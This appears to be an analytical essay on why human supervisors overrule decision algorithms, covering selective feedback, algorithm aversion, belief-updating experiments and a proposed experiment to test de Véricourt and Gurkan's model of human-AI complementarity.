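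With C−, requiring both flags gives a combined error of 0.575, compared with 0.50 for the doctor or C− alone and 0.425 for the correct rule. The team could have done better than either member, but learning made it do worse. The doctor's and C−'s judgments both shape the team's decisions forever, which counts as complementarity if the standard is lasting joint use.

Raw accuracy is just as misleading here. The wrong rule classifies 92% of patients correctly, compared with 87% for C− alone, 75% for the doctor and only 70% for the correct rule. A hospital that judged the team by raw accuracy would think the doctors were using a good rule, even though it misses 550 of every 1,000 cancers.

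Averaging over unknown machines doesn't support the claim this time. The learning doctor has a combined error of 0.425 with C+ and 0.575 with C−. If the two machines are equally common, the average is 0.50, the same as ignoring the machine or always following it. Learning preserves the available gain with C+ but causes an equal loss with C−.

The remedy from the base model should work here too, although the proof that it always leads the supervisor to the truth covers only the better and worse types. C+ flags 45% of all patients and C− flags 15%, so a doctor who knew the prevalence and counted the flags would soon notice that a machine flagging 15% is probably not C+. The doctor would then accept either flag, and the team would keep its gain.

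### Mistrust or missing evidence

Whatever its effect on the team's performance, incomplete learning is a serious rival to algorithm aversion as an explanation of why people overrule machines. De Véricourt and Gurkan cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey with the phrase "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err" in its title. Aversion in this sense is, like incomplete learning, a response to evidence. An averse doctor gives each of the algorithm's errors too much weight, whereas the unbiased doctor in the model weighs each error correctly but sees an unrepresentative selection of cases.

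A strong reaction to errors is therefore poor evidence of aversion, because even the unbiased doctor in the biopsy example reacts 3.4 times as strongly to a false alarm as to a confirmed cancer.

*Learning to Trust* (2026) finds a similar imbalance among people who worked with an overconfident AI. A model fitted to their behaviour included a learning rate for their general trust in the AI, which measures how much one result changes that trust. The rate was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. With other patterns of AI confidence, the two rates were closer, or trust changed more after right answers. The paper concludes that people learn most from the results that best reveal how the AI's confidence relates to its accuracy. If that is right, some of what looks like aversion may be sensible learning, though the figures alone don't show whether people reacted by the right amount.

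Aversion also explains only one kind of mistake. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) describes algorithm aversion as excessive doubt that leads to unnecessary monitoring, and contrasts it with overreliance, where people monitor too little and carry out what the machine recommends. A supervisor with neither bias can make both mistakes, depending on the machine and the prevalence.

However, the learning model does not explain every case of overreliance. The survey also describes a pilot study in which legal experts using a faulty system adopted recommendations based on irrelevant or random factors. It compares this to a placebo effect, in which the mere presence of a prediction creates trust. A supervisor who learns only from verified results would need to see some favourable results before trusting the machine that much.

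People may also fail to learn from the cases they do check. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes whether repeated evidence changes people's stated beliefs at all from how far it changes them. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, every biopsy changes the doctor's belief. If a random half of the biopsies left it unchanged, the doctor would learn more slowly, but in the long run would still follow the better algorithm in 43% of cases, because the upward and downward drifts would shrink equally. Such general inertia can delay learning without changing the long-run result. Ignoring only the unchecked cases is more harmful because it distorts the evidence.

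The two explanations also suggest different remedies. If doctors overrule a good algorithm out of mistrust, a hospital can try to build trust. ESMT Berlin similarly describes the research as showing that trust in a machine's ability is key to learning how to use it effectively. The base model lends this little support, since at a prevalence of 0.1 it is the obedient doctor who loses faith in the better algorithm. Trust helps such a doctor learn only if they also take account of the patients nobody checks.

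Letting people adjust an algorithm's answers is another proposed remedy for aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2018 that people will use imperfect algorithms if they can modify them even slightly. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's learning model, a sense of control would have no lasting effect unless it changed which patients had biopsies or what the doctor learned from patients who did not have one.

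Mistrust and missing evidence can occur together, and then their effects add up. An unbiased doctor working with the better algorithm has a long-run combined error of 0.37. This rises to about 0.47 if the doctor gives the algorithm's errors twice their proper weight, and to 0.50 if the doctor rejects the algorithm altogether. The algorithm alone would still have an error of 0.20. Missing evidence cannot explain all overruling, since the fact-checkers had feedback on every statement.

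## How people learn an algorithm's accuracy in experiments

Missing evidence can explain why people overrule the machine only if they learn roughly like the supervisor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model. That supervisor updates by the right amount on every case they check, ignores the rest, and follows the machine whenever they believe it is the better judge. Experiments have tested these three assumptions separately, and none holds exactly.

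### Updating in the right direction, but too little

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested the assumption about updating in a preregistered experiment. They had 240 people do three tasks with the same simulated AI assistant, which was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day trip and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten trials of each task. After every trial they saw the right answer, whether or not they had used the AI, and said how likely the AI was to be right next time.

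The researchers compared each change in belief with the ideal one,

change in belief = (f − m) / (n₀ + t).

Here m is the ideal belief before the trial, f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of answers seen so far, including this one. n₀ measures how firmly someone holds their starting belief, counted in imaginary earlier answers. To estimate it, the researchers asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and if it were wrong. Someone who starts at 50% and answers "60%" and "40%" treats the starting belief as worth four earlier answers, because (1 − 0.5)/(4 + 1) is 0.1.

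Participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have (0.52 of the ideal step, standard error 0.06). In the example, a right answer would raise the belief to about 55% instead of 60%. The ideal step is based on people's own forecasts of how they would react, so some of the shortfall may arise because they overestimated how much one answer would sway them. Fewer than half of the trials passed the strictest quality check on those forecasts, but looser checks gave similar results, between 0.47 and 0.49.

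Slow updating does little to weaken the learning explanation, because halving every update delays learning without changing the long-run result. Discounting only the algorithm's successes would matter much more. Giving successes half their proper weight while counting errors in full has the same long-run effect as giving errors twice their proper weight, so the doctor in the biopsy example would follow the better algorithm in 11% of cases instead of 43%. Biswas and colleagues' main analysis fits a single updating rate to successes and failures, so it cannot distinguish uniformly slow updating from discounting only successes.

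People can also weigh the same record differently depending on whose it is. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and asked whether they would count on the next outcome being a success. Everyone saw the same sequences, but some participants believed the sequences came from an AI model predicting share prices, some from a human forecaster, and some from dice. Seeing five or six successes rather than two or three raised people's expectations most for the human, less for the AI, and least for the dice.

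These participants reacted less to an AI's record, including its failures, than to a person's, which doesn't quite fit a simple account of algorithm aversion. But they were only observing the record and had no decision of their own that the AI could spoil. Share prices are also so hard to predict that a cautious reaction to any forecaster's record is sensible.

### Judging a machine by what people find hard

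The supervisor in the model treats every false alarm as equally informative. People treat some errors as more informative than others, and they have good reason to when they judge other people. Suppose an able student gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 70% and 20% right. A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be able or weak should lower the probability that the student is able to 14% after a wrong answer to an easy question, but only to 33% after a wrong answer to a hard one. The teacher should raise it to 58% after a right answer to an easy question and to 75% after a right answer to a hard one.

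Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI Performance*, found that people reason about AI in the same way. They collected 414 questions from an international school mathematics test, measured how hard people found each one, and gave the questions to ChatGPT. It got 82% right, while human test-takers got 67%, and its success was unrelated to how hard people found the question. Another 911 people predicted ChatGPT's answers, and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person.

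On average, people expected ChatGPT to get 80% of questions right, which was almost exactly its actual score. But they could barely predict which questions it would get right. Their predictions explained 0.2% of the variation in its performance, compared with 39% when they predicted a person's, because they expected ChatGPT to do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. When the researchers revealed one of ChatGPT's results, people lowered their expectations more after a failure on an easy question than after one on a hard question, and raised them more after a success on a hard question than after one on an easy question.

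So people can be right about a machine's overall accuracy and still be wrong about when to follow it. This could especially hurt the teams with the most to gain. The complementary AI in Hemmer and colleagues' image experiment was valuable because it made its mistakes on pictures that people found easy. If its users judged it as Dreyfuss and Raux's participants judged ChatGPT, these mistakes would reduce their trust the most.

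Dreyfuss and Raux also model how such beliefs would affect a firm deciding whether to replace a worker with AI on easy tasks, hard tasks or both. In their model, using AI for only one kind of task is never a stable choice, even if it is the most profitable. A firm that sees the AI outperform the worker at one kind concludes that the AI has more ability than the worker, and so expects it to do better at the other kind too. This result is theoretical, and the experiment behind it gave people only one piece of evidence about the AI. People who had seen ChatGPT fail at a dozen easy questions and succeed at a dozen hard ones might well stop judging it as they would a student.

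### Trust from another task

People's starting beliefs also depend on things unrelated to the task. In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief about 3 points higher. A simpler analysis gave about 4 points, but that figure is partly due to some people giving high ratings to everything. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation was associated with a starting belief about 8 points higher.

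The researchers regard any carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. I think that is too strict. Participants knew they were dealing with the same assistant, and someone who has watched it do badly at grammar has some reason to doubt its travel plans. If participants made a mistake, it was in how much they carried over, and the experiment has no benchmark for the right amount.

In the supervision model, a starting belief has a lasting effect only when the machine is worse and prevalence is high. In the clinic where 80% of patients are sick, trust left over from using a good algorithm could lead a doctor to adopt a bad one permanently.

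### Filling in the outcomes nobody saw

The learning explanation depends most on the assumption that people ignore unchecked cases. If the doctor gives those cases even a third of their proper weight, the doctor no longer stays in doubt forever. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning for years without algorithms. For example, an employer finds out how good an applicant is only by hiring them.

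The best-known experiment is *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist, 2007), which Ghaffarzadegan details in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning* (2008). Sixty-four people tried to pick out profitable companies using four clues, and half of the companies were profitable. One group saw the result for every company over 120 trials. The other saw results only for the companies they picked, over 240 trials. In a final test of 60 companies without feedback, the group that had seen every result picked 52% of the companies, and the other group picked 33%.

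The second group must therefore have missed at least a third of the profitable companies, but Elwin and colleagues report that selective feedback did not impair performance overall. They conclude that people record the outcomes they see and reconstruct the rest, mostly by assuming that the companies they rejected were bad. Three further experiments in *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* support this idea. When people had not seen a case's outcome, they remembered the case as if it had had the outcome they thought most likely.

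A simulation by Ghaffarzadegan shows why this makes people cautious. The simulated decision-makers pick every company above a threshold and adjust the threshold after each mistake they notice. They raise it after bad picks and would lower it after missed opportunities, but those who assume all their rejections are correct never notice a missed opportunity, so their threshold keeps rising. The simulation reproduces the 33% only if people believe most of their rejections were right.

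The harm from selective feedback depends on how common good cases are. *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) varied the share of cases in which a positive decision was right. At 50% and 80%, people who got feedback only after positive decisions made fewer positive decisions than people who got feedback every time. At 20%, both groups eventually made about the same number, although the group with selective feedback took longer to reach it. This is probably because, when good cases are rare, it is nearly correct to assume that the rejected ones were bad. After 300 trials, the groups differed little in overall performance.

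The supervision model's predictions depend on whether people fill in missing outcomes or ignore them. Suppose the doctor in the biopsy example assumes that every patient who has no biopsy is healthy. The doctor then counts each all-clear for such a patient as a success and each flag as a false alarm. The table shows the average change per patient in the log-odds that the algorithm is the better type, when it really is. The first two rows use the original prevalence and threshold of 0.1, and the last two use the clinic where both are 0.8.

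| Prevalence | Whom the doctor follows | Ignores unseen outcomes | Assumes untreated or untested patients are healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The algorithm | −0.088 | +0.244 |
| 0.1 | Their own signal | +0.068 | +0.190 |
| 0.8 | The algorithm | +0.264 | +0.370 |
| 0.8 | Their own signal | +0.147 | −0.060 |

At a prevalence of 0.1, a doctor who fills in the missing outcomes no longer stays in doubt indefinitely. When the doctor follows the better algorithm, it clears 820 of every 1,000 patients, and the doctor counts all 820 as successes. Ten of them have cancer, but miscounting them has little effect. When the doctor follows the worse algorithm, the belief that it is the better one still falls, so the doctor learns which algorithm it is in both cases.

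In the clinic, the same habit can lead a doctor to reject the better algorithm for good, a failure that the original model rules out. A doctor relying on their own signal leaves 350 of every 1,000 patients untreated, and the algorithm flags 195 of them. Of those 195, 180 are sick, but the doctor assumes that not treating them was right and counts all 195 as false alarms. The doctor could avoid this by filling in the likelier outcome instead, because at such a high threshold many untreated patients are probably sick.

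If doctors are like the participants who picked companies, incomplete learning is a weaker explanation of why they overrule good algorithms when disease is rare. But those participants were learning about companies, not about an adviser. A doctor might assume that a patient was healthy without crediting the algorithm with a correct prediction.

*What you see*, an article on how people process selected information, lends some support to the original assumption. It suggests that people may never ask what they are not being shown. Which habit people follow may depend on whether they can see the missing cases. The people who picked companies had looked at every company they rejected, and a doctor has likewise met the patients who go home without a biopsy. Someone reading a report on last month's biopsies has not met those patients and could easily forget about them.

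Selective feedback may also work differently if the machine changes. In *The dynamics of choice in a changing world* (Avrahami, Kareev and Fiedler, 2016), 427 people chose repeatedly between options whose values changed several times without warning. Their patterns of choice depended on whether they saw what every option would have paid or only what their chosen option paid. De Véricourt and Gurkan's model assumes that the machine never changes, although a hospital may update its software every few months.

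### From belief to reliance

A supervisor who has learned how accurate the algorithm is still has to act on that knowledge. In the original biopsy example, the doctor switches abruptly at a belief of 0.5. Biswas and colleagues measured something similar by letting participants choose, on each trial, whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them.

Participants with a higher opinion of the AI delegated more decisions to it. Those with more confidence in their own ability delegated fewer, even when the researchers held beliefs about the AI constant. The estimates imply that raising someone's belief in the AI from 50% to 90% roughly doubles the odds of delegating, while the same rise in self-confidence roughly halves them. Someone who delegated half the time at the lower belief in the AI would delegate about 68% of the time at the higher one.

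In the model, doubt can persist even if a doctor's behaviour responds gradually to their belief. Suppose the doctor becomes steadily more likely to follow the algorithm as their belief rises, from almost never to almost always. The upward and downward drifts in belief still have to cancel out, so the belief hovers around the level at which the doctor follows the better algorithm in 43% of cases. If the doctor followed it 60% of the time whatever they believed, the belief would sink towards zero.

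Reliance can also depend on beliefs unsupported by evidence. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave people transcripts of an old American television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants made their own guesses about five transcripts, then saw guesses from an AI, GPT-4, and could switch. The researchers picked the transcripts so that GPT-4 guessed correctly on 20%, 40% or 60% of them, compared with an average of a third for random guessing.

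People who didn't know that their adviser was only 20% accurate relied on it so much that they did worse than they had alone. Those who knew relied on it less and avoided the loss. With the 60% adviser, people did better than alone whether or not they knew its accuracy. The researchers attributed the excessive reliance to people's expectations, which were far too high for the worst adviser and about right for the best. The three advisers came with different transcripts, and people's own guesses were also worse than chance on the transcripts where GPT-4 did worst. The cleanest evidence therefore comes from comparing people who had the same adviser but differed in whether they knew its accuracy.

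Telling people an algorithm's accuracy helps, but it does not always lead them to make full use of the algorithm. Psychology students in Sydney judged whether dots on a screen were drifting left or right, knowing that an algorithm they could consult was right 70% of the time. On their own, the students were right about 95% of the time on easy images and did little better than chance on hard ones. In an experiment with 162 students, they asked for advice on 30% to 40% of the hard images and 8% of the easy ones, so they mostly sought it where the algorithm was more accurate than they were. But they got only 61% of the hard images right, and would have got 70% if they had followed the algorithm every time.

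In a follow-up with 65 students, the instructions told about half of them that using the algorithm for the hard images was the best strategy. These students consulted it on 56% of the hard images and the other students on 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong beliefs about the algorithm's accuracy can't explain very well why the students who were told this didn't consult it more often. They may have wanted to practise or to beat the algorithm, and they also had to wait a second each time they consulted it. Seeing the algorithm make mistakes early on didn't make students use it less later, perhaps because they already expected it to be wrong 30% of the time.

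Some students also asked for advice on easy images, where it could hardly help them. They may have been checking the algorithm against answers they already knew. The supervisor in De Véricourt and Gurkan's model never tests the machine just to learn its accuracy, which is reasonable when a test requires a biopsy. But a radiologist can test an algorithm on an obvious tumour without harming the patient.

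Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025), in *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, distinguish between learning from an AI, which improves people's own judgment, and learning about it, which improves how they weigh its advice. In their experiment, 288 people predicted house prices. Working with an AI whose rules they could read improved the predictions they made alone, especially if the AI used only a few of the available facts. Working with a black-box AI, or one with more complicated rules, made them less likely to wrongly discount its advice. The participants who started out best at the task did best with the black box, while the weakest did best with readable rules of moderate complexity.

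This counts against the idea that people must understand an algorithm to use it well. But people who give more weight to a black box's advice haven't necessarily learned how accurate it is. They may just find less to object to in a rule they can't see, in which case hiding the rule would also make them follow a bad algorithm more readily.

The two kinds of learning can be completely separate. In an experiment in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people judged how likely it was that a cell in an image was a "blast", first over 100 trials with feedback. In the next phase, they saw an AI's predictions instead of the true answers, and had heard that the AI was about 94% accurate. They could use those predictions to improve their own judgments, but could check the AI only against what they had already learned. In de Véricourt and Gurkan's model, by contrast, the supervisor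 learns about the machine while their own accuracy never changes.

### Doubt that lasts longer than an experiment

A search found no direct test of de Véricourt and Gurkan's model. In such a test, people would have to work with an algorithm of unknown accuracy and see outcomes only for the cases in which they act. The selective-feedback experiments did not include an algorithm, and Biswas and colleagues showed participants every outcome.

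Their experiment was also too short to show that anyone would hesitate indefinitely. Each person did 30 trials, only ten at each level of accuracy. With the numbers from the biopsy example, an ideal learner who saw every outcome would need about 20 cases to go from even odds to 99% certainty that the better algorithm is better, if the evidence built up at its average rate. Someone who updated at half the ideal rate would need about 40. So a person still wavering after ten trials may be on the way to the truth, and even one who wavers through all 30 may be learning slowly rather than permanently in doubt. Longer experiments are feasible, and some of Stewart and colleagues' participants still seemed to be learning after 500 trials.

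## How to test the explanations against each other

Many results fit more than one explanation. In the house-price experiment, for example, the photograph gave people private information but also narrowed the accuracy gap. A better test changes one factor and holds the others fixed.

The table shows what each explanation predicts when taken alone. For accuracy, information and errors, the predictions are about the team's gain over its better member, measured in expected loss. For learning, they are about the supervisor's doubt over a machine that is in fact better, because de Véricourt and Gurkan's model describes that doubt.

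| What changes | Accuracy | Information | Errors | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap widens | Gain shrinks | Same gain | Same gain | Doubt persists |
| One member gets private evidence | Same gain | Gain grows | Same gain | Doubt persists |
| Errors overlap less | Same gain | Same gain | Gain grows | Doubt persists |
| Supervisor sees every outcome, not only those after acting | Same gain | Same gain | Same gain | Doubt ends |
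| Prevalence rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and r with it | Same gain | Same gain | Same gain | Doubt gives way to trust |
| Supervisor handles more cases | Same gain | Same gain | Same gain | Doubt persists if outcomes are selective, ends if they are complete |

The learning explanation also predicts that, if lasting doubt makes teams better, their gain will disappear once the supervisor sees every outcome. The earlier calculations suggest that it does not.

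Changing one factor alone is hard but possible. Every AI in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) was right 66% of the time, but the AIs differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers scored this ability on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When this score was 0.1 higher, the team's gain over its better member was about two percentage points larger. Because the AIs were all equally accurate, their accuracy cannot explain that difference.

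### Looking for the gain before anyone works together

The easiest test to run requires no interaction between people and the machine. Researchers collect separate judgments of the same cases from both, along with a confidence rating for each judgment. They use half of the cases to find the best rule for combining the two judgments, then apply that rule unchanged to the other half. Testing the rule on the same cases used to find it would make it look better than it is, because it would partly fit chance patterns in those cases.

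If the rule beats both the human and the machine on the held-out cases, a team could outperform either alone even before a supervisor has learned anything about the machine. Learning might still explain how much of that potential gain a live team achieves. If the rule doesn't beat both, the result is harder to interpret, because the rule uses only their answers and confidence, while a person who sees the machine's answer can look at the image again.

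*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested several such rules. On one set of 717 questions, Anthropic's model Sonnet was right 53.4% of the time and unaided people 46.1%. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have given 70.4%, 17 points more than Sonnet alone. But the best rule for combining the two sets of answers reached only 53.2%, slightly below Sonnet's own score.

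The test also needs many cases. With the doctor and machine C+, requiring both flags lowers the combined error from 0.50 to 0.425. An 80% chance of detecting that gain would require about 540 sick patients and 540 healthy ones in the held-out half. Some of the experiments described earlier used only twelve or fifteen images, which is far too few.

Judgments made separately can also be a poor guide to what a live team would do. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), an AI withheld predictions that were likely to mislead clinicians. Clinicians who knew that it had withheld a prediction missed significantly more true cases. Simulations of such a system usually leave out this effect because they assume that people who get no prediction decide as they would alone.

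### Following too rarely, or in the wrong cases

Once researchers know how much gain is available, they can ask how a live team loses it. Guo and colleagues, who proposed the ideal decision-maker as a benchmark, split the loss in two. They first measure the person's reliance level, γ, which is the share of disagreements in which the person follows the machine. They then calculate the best score that an ideal decision-maker could reach with the same reliance level:

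reliance loss = R − R(γ)

discrimination loss = R(γ) − B

R is the ideal decision-maker's unrestricted score, R(γ) is the ideal decision-maker's score when limited to the person's reliance level, and B is the person's actual score. Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

The doctor in the earlier example disagrees with an algorithm about 100 patients and ends up right about 60, although copying the algorithm would have given 70. Suppose the algorithm is confident about 60 patients and right about 54 of them, and unsure about the other 40 and right about 16. An ideal decision-maker follows the algorithm when it is confident and the doctor's initial judgment otherwise, and is right about 54 + 24 = 78 patients.

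The doctor accepted the algorithm's answer 50 times. An ideal decision-maker who could accept only 50 answers would choose only confident ones and be right about 70 patients. The doctor therefore loses 8 right answers by following the algorithm too rarely, and another 10 by following it in the wrong cases. Encouraging the doctor to trust the algorithm more would not fix the second problem.

Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. The teams outperformed both the people and the AI working alone. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to help further because people relied on the AI too much. People did rely on it too much, but this caused almost none of the loss, nearly all of which was discrimination loss.

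In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, even the ideal decision-maker barely improved on the AI alone, so a team's failure to outperform both the person and the AI there is weak evidence about how well people use advice.

Incomplete learning should produce a different pattern of losses. The doctor in the biopsy example should follow the better algorithm whenever they disagree, but does so only 43% of the time. Over the whole period, about 70% of the resulting loss is reliance loss. The rest counts as discrimination loss only because an ideal decision-maker who could follow the algorithm in just 43% of disagreements would do so for the patients where it matters most. If researchers analyze the periods of trust and distrust separately, all of the loss is reliance loss. To do this, they need to keep the order of the decisions, which is lost in an average over all trials.

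The benchmark can also be too high. If every case is unique, a computer that fits the data perfectly appears able to predict every right answer. Guo and colleagues treat the resulting score as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group, and score those choices on data they set aside.

### Crossing feedback, information and prevalence

Existing studies provide little evidence on the effect of feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reports that only 10 of the 74 studies in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gave any participants the right answers, and none varied this experimentally. Compared with their better member, teams averaged g = 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The estimated difference of 0.34 has an interval from −0.01 to 0.69, and studies that gave feedback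 may have differed in other ways.

A newer paper, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), comes closer with two experiments. In the first, participants saw the right answers and adjusted their reliance to the AI's accuracy within a few rounds. In the second, participants got no feedback, and the researchers predicted that the AI's quality would affect reliance less. Testing De Véricourt and Gurkan's model requires a third setup, in which feedback depends on what the participant decides.

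Participants could play factory inspectors who decide whether to open sealed devices that may be faulty. For each device, they look at a noisy image and record a first answer, then see an algorithm's recommendation and make a final decision. The images are equally difficult, and people judge about 75% of them correctly. Participants know that their algorithm is equally likely to be a better version, which is right 90% of the time, or a worse one, which is right 60% of the time. The researchers simulate both versions and make their errors independent of the participants' errors.

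The experiment would vary three things:

- **Feedback.** Half of the participants learn the truth about every device, and half only about those they open.
- **Information.** Half see only the image, which the algorithm also has. The other half also get a note revealing the truth about one device in three. Their remaining images are harder, so that they are right 62.5% of the time on those and still 75% overall.
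- **Prevalence.** Either 10% or 40% of the devices are faulty, and participants know which. The action threshold moves with prevalence, so a missed fault costs 9 times as much as a needless opening in the first case and 1.5 times as much in the second.

Changing r along with p keeps the decision rule the same, so a change in behaviour cannot simply be a sensible response to different stakes. The notes leave the accuracy gap and the error overlap unchanged. In both information conditions, the participant alone has a combined error of 0.50 and the better algorithm 0.20, and both are wrong about 2.5% of devices. Only the potential differs, at zero without the notes and 0.067 with them, because the best team uses the note where there is one and follows the algorithm elsewhere.

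For participants who have the better algorithm and learn as the model assumes, the combined errors in the long run would be:

| Prevalence and feedback | Image only | Image and notes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, selective | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| 0.1, full | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.4, selective | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.4, full | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The model predicts endless hesitation only in the first row, which is also the only row where a team with useful private information fails to beat the algorithm. If permanent doubt produced complementarity, the teams in that row should perform best.

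The figure of 0.29 depends on participants not using the notes to check the algorithm. A note saying that a device is sound shows whether the algorithm was right about it, even if nobody opens the device. If participants check the algorithm this way, they learn that it is the better version and reach 0.13. Private information would then both correct some of the algorithm's mistakes and show when it can be trusted.

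### Enough cases, and an honest measure of belief

An experiment with 30 trials, the median in the meta-analysis, could find complementarity and miss its later collapse. Participants with notes and selective feedback have weak evidence about the other devices, so they should follow the algorithm unless they are more than about 92% sure that it is the worse version. Starting from even odds, at a prevalence of 0.1, they would need about 47 cases to become that sure. Until then, they would beat the algorithm.

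Correct learning can be slow too. With image-only evidence, selective feedback and a prevalence of 0.4, a participant would need about 73 cases to become 99% sure which algorithm is better, and someone who updates slowly would need more. Three hundred cases, spread over several sessions, would give participants time to learn this. The main comparison would use the last 100 cases. In those, participants should follow the better algorithm almost always at a prevalence of 0.4, but in only 43% of cases at 0.1.

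Fifty people per group would see about 500 faulty devices in those last 100 cases at the lower prevalence. Because one person's decisions resemble each other, the analysis should resample whole participants rather than single decisions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) does this for teams managing stock, who scored 0.534 against the better benchmark's 0.484. But the researchers held the three problems fixed, so their very small p-value does not show how the teams would do on other problems. Giving each inspector a fresh random sequence of devices would avoid this.

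Decisions alone do not reveal what people believe, since someone may trust the algorithm and still enjoy overruling it. Every ten cases, inspectors should therefore state the probability that they have the better version. Payment can encourage honesty. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, participants' chance of winning $4 depended on their average Brier score, the squared distance between the probability they gave and the truth. The inspectors' answers would be scored against the version they actually had, which the researchers would reveal at the end.

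Some participants should also state their belief just before and after a device they leave closed. In the base model this belief doesn't change, whereas someone who makes full use of the evidence should raise it after two all-clears. But frequent questions may prompt people to think about cases they would otherwise ignore, so another group should state their belief only at the end.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave participants AI advice without feedback, and it suggests further variations. Researchers could reveal the true answer, the AI's accuracy, or how both the participant's first judgment and the AI's recommendation turned out. A summary of how often the algorithm raises a flag would be especially useful for the inspectors. If the summary alone ended their hesitation, they had hesitated because they neglected evidence, not because they disliked algorithms.

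### Results that would count against each explanation

The strong form of the accuracy explanation would fail if inspectors with notes, working with the better algorithm, beat that algorithm alone, because the inspectors are far less accurate than it is even with the notes. If the notes brought no gain even with full feedback, the information explanation would be weaker as an account of what teams achieve, though the potential for a gain would remain. A gain just as large without the notes would suggest that the images gave people more to contribute than the researchers intended. The no-interaction test should detect this in a pilot.

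The error explanation needs a separate experiment, because this one keeps the overlap between human and machine errors fixed. Researchers could use machine C+, since the gain it offers depends on that overlap. They could record each participant's first answers and then choose which cases the simulated machine gets wrong, varying the overlap between groups without changing how often the machine misses faults or raises false alarms. If teams did no better as the overlap fell, even after learning the right rule, low overlap would not explain their success. The machine's errors should also be equally easy to spot in every group, which was not true in the image experiment with the complementary AI.

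Incomplete learning makes the predictions that are easiest to refute. It would not explain overruling if inspectors with selective feedback came to trust the better algorithm as quickly as those with full feedback, or if prevalence made no difference. If every group overruled the algorithm equally often, that would point to mistrust, overconfidence or habit. If people hesitated where the model predicts but did worse than the algorithm, the model's account of doubt would be right, but the abstract's claim about complementarity would be wrong.

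### When nobody knows the truth

Outside an experiment, the decisions researchers want to evaluate determine which true answers they can see, which is called the selective-labels problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of child-maltreatment hotlines, where the outcome becomes known only if a screener takes the case further. The problem limits what researchers can measure, and is separate from verification bias, which distorts what the supervisor believes.

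Suppose a doctor works with C+ and correctly orders a biopsy only when both flag the patient. Out of 1,000 patients, C+ flags about 292 whom the doctor does not. C+ alone would have sent all of them for a biopsy, but the team sends none. At r = 0.1, the team beats C+ if fewer than 10% of these patients have cancer. In the example, 7.7% do, so the team achieves complementarity, but the hospital's biopsy results don't show it.

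Records can sometimes rule out complementarity. Per 1,000 patients, the doctor who keeps wavering about the better algorithm orders about 120 biopsies against its advice. About 115 find nothing and a little over 4 find cancer. If a missed cancer counts as much as nine needless biopsies, the harm from these decisions outweighs the benefit by the equivalent of about 77 needless biopsies. The doctor also ignores about 51 of the algorithm's flags, which avoids at most 51 needless biopsies, so following the algorithm throughout would have been better.

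Random audits address the problem most directly. The hospital would test a random sample of unchecked patients. It could focus on those for whom the team and one of its members would decide differently, since the others do not affect the comparison. Even so, it would take more than a thousand audits to reliably distinguish a cancer rate of 7.7% from 10%, and over 900 of those patients would be healthy. This is reasonable for a cheap second scan but hard to justify for a biopsy. Doctors who saw the audit results would also learn from them, which could remove the doubt that the audit was meant to measure.

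Random assignment makes the extra tests unnecessary. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly vary whether the decision-maker sees the AI's recommendation for each case. On average, the two groups contain the same proportion of sick patients. If doctors with the algorithm find 81 cancers per 1,000 patients and doctors without it find 75, the doctors with the algorithm must also miss 6 fewer, although nobody knows how many either group missed. Researchers can count needless biopsies in both groups, so they can calculate the difference in expected loss.

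This identifies the gain over the human alone. For the machine alone, the method gives only a range, because nobody knows what would have happened to some of the patients on whom the doctor and the algorithm disagreed. The range is narrower when they disagree less.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied it to interim data on 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decided whether to require cash bail. The missing outcomes are the reverse of those in the biopsy example, because behavior after release without bail can be observed only in people who were released that way. The algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve the judges' decisions, and the algorithm alone did worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail unnecessarily.

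The method relies on the assumption that advice on one case doesn't affect decisions on later ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues make this assumption more plausible by using only first arrests. But if the learning explanation is right, a doctor's decisions depend on what the algorithm got right before. A doctor who saw its advice for only half of the patients would also learn more slowly. To test that explanation, a hospital should randomize by doctor rather than by patient, so that each doctor works either with the algorithm or without it throughout.

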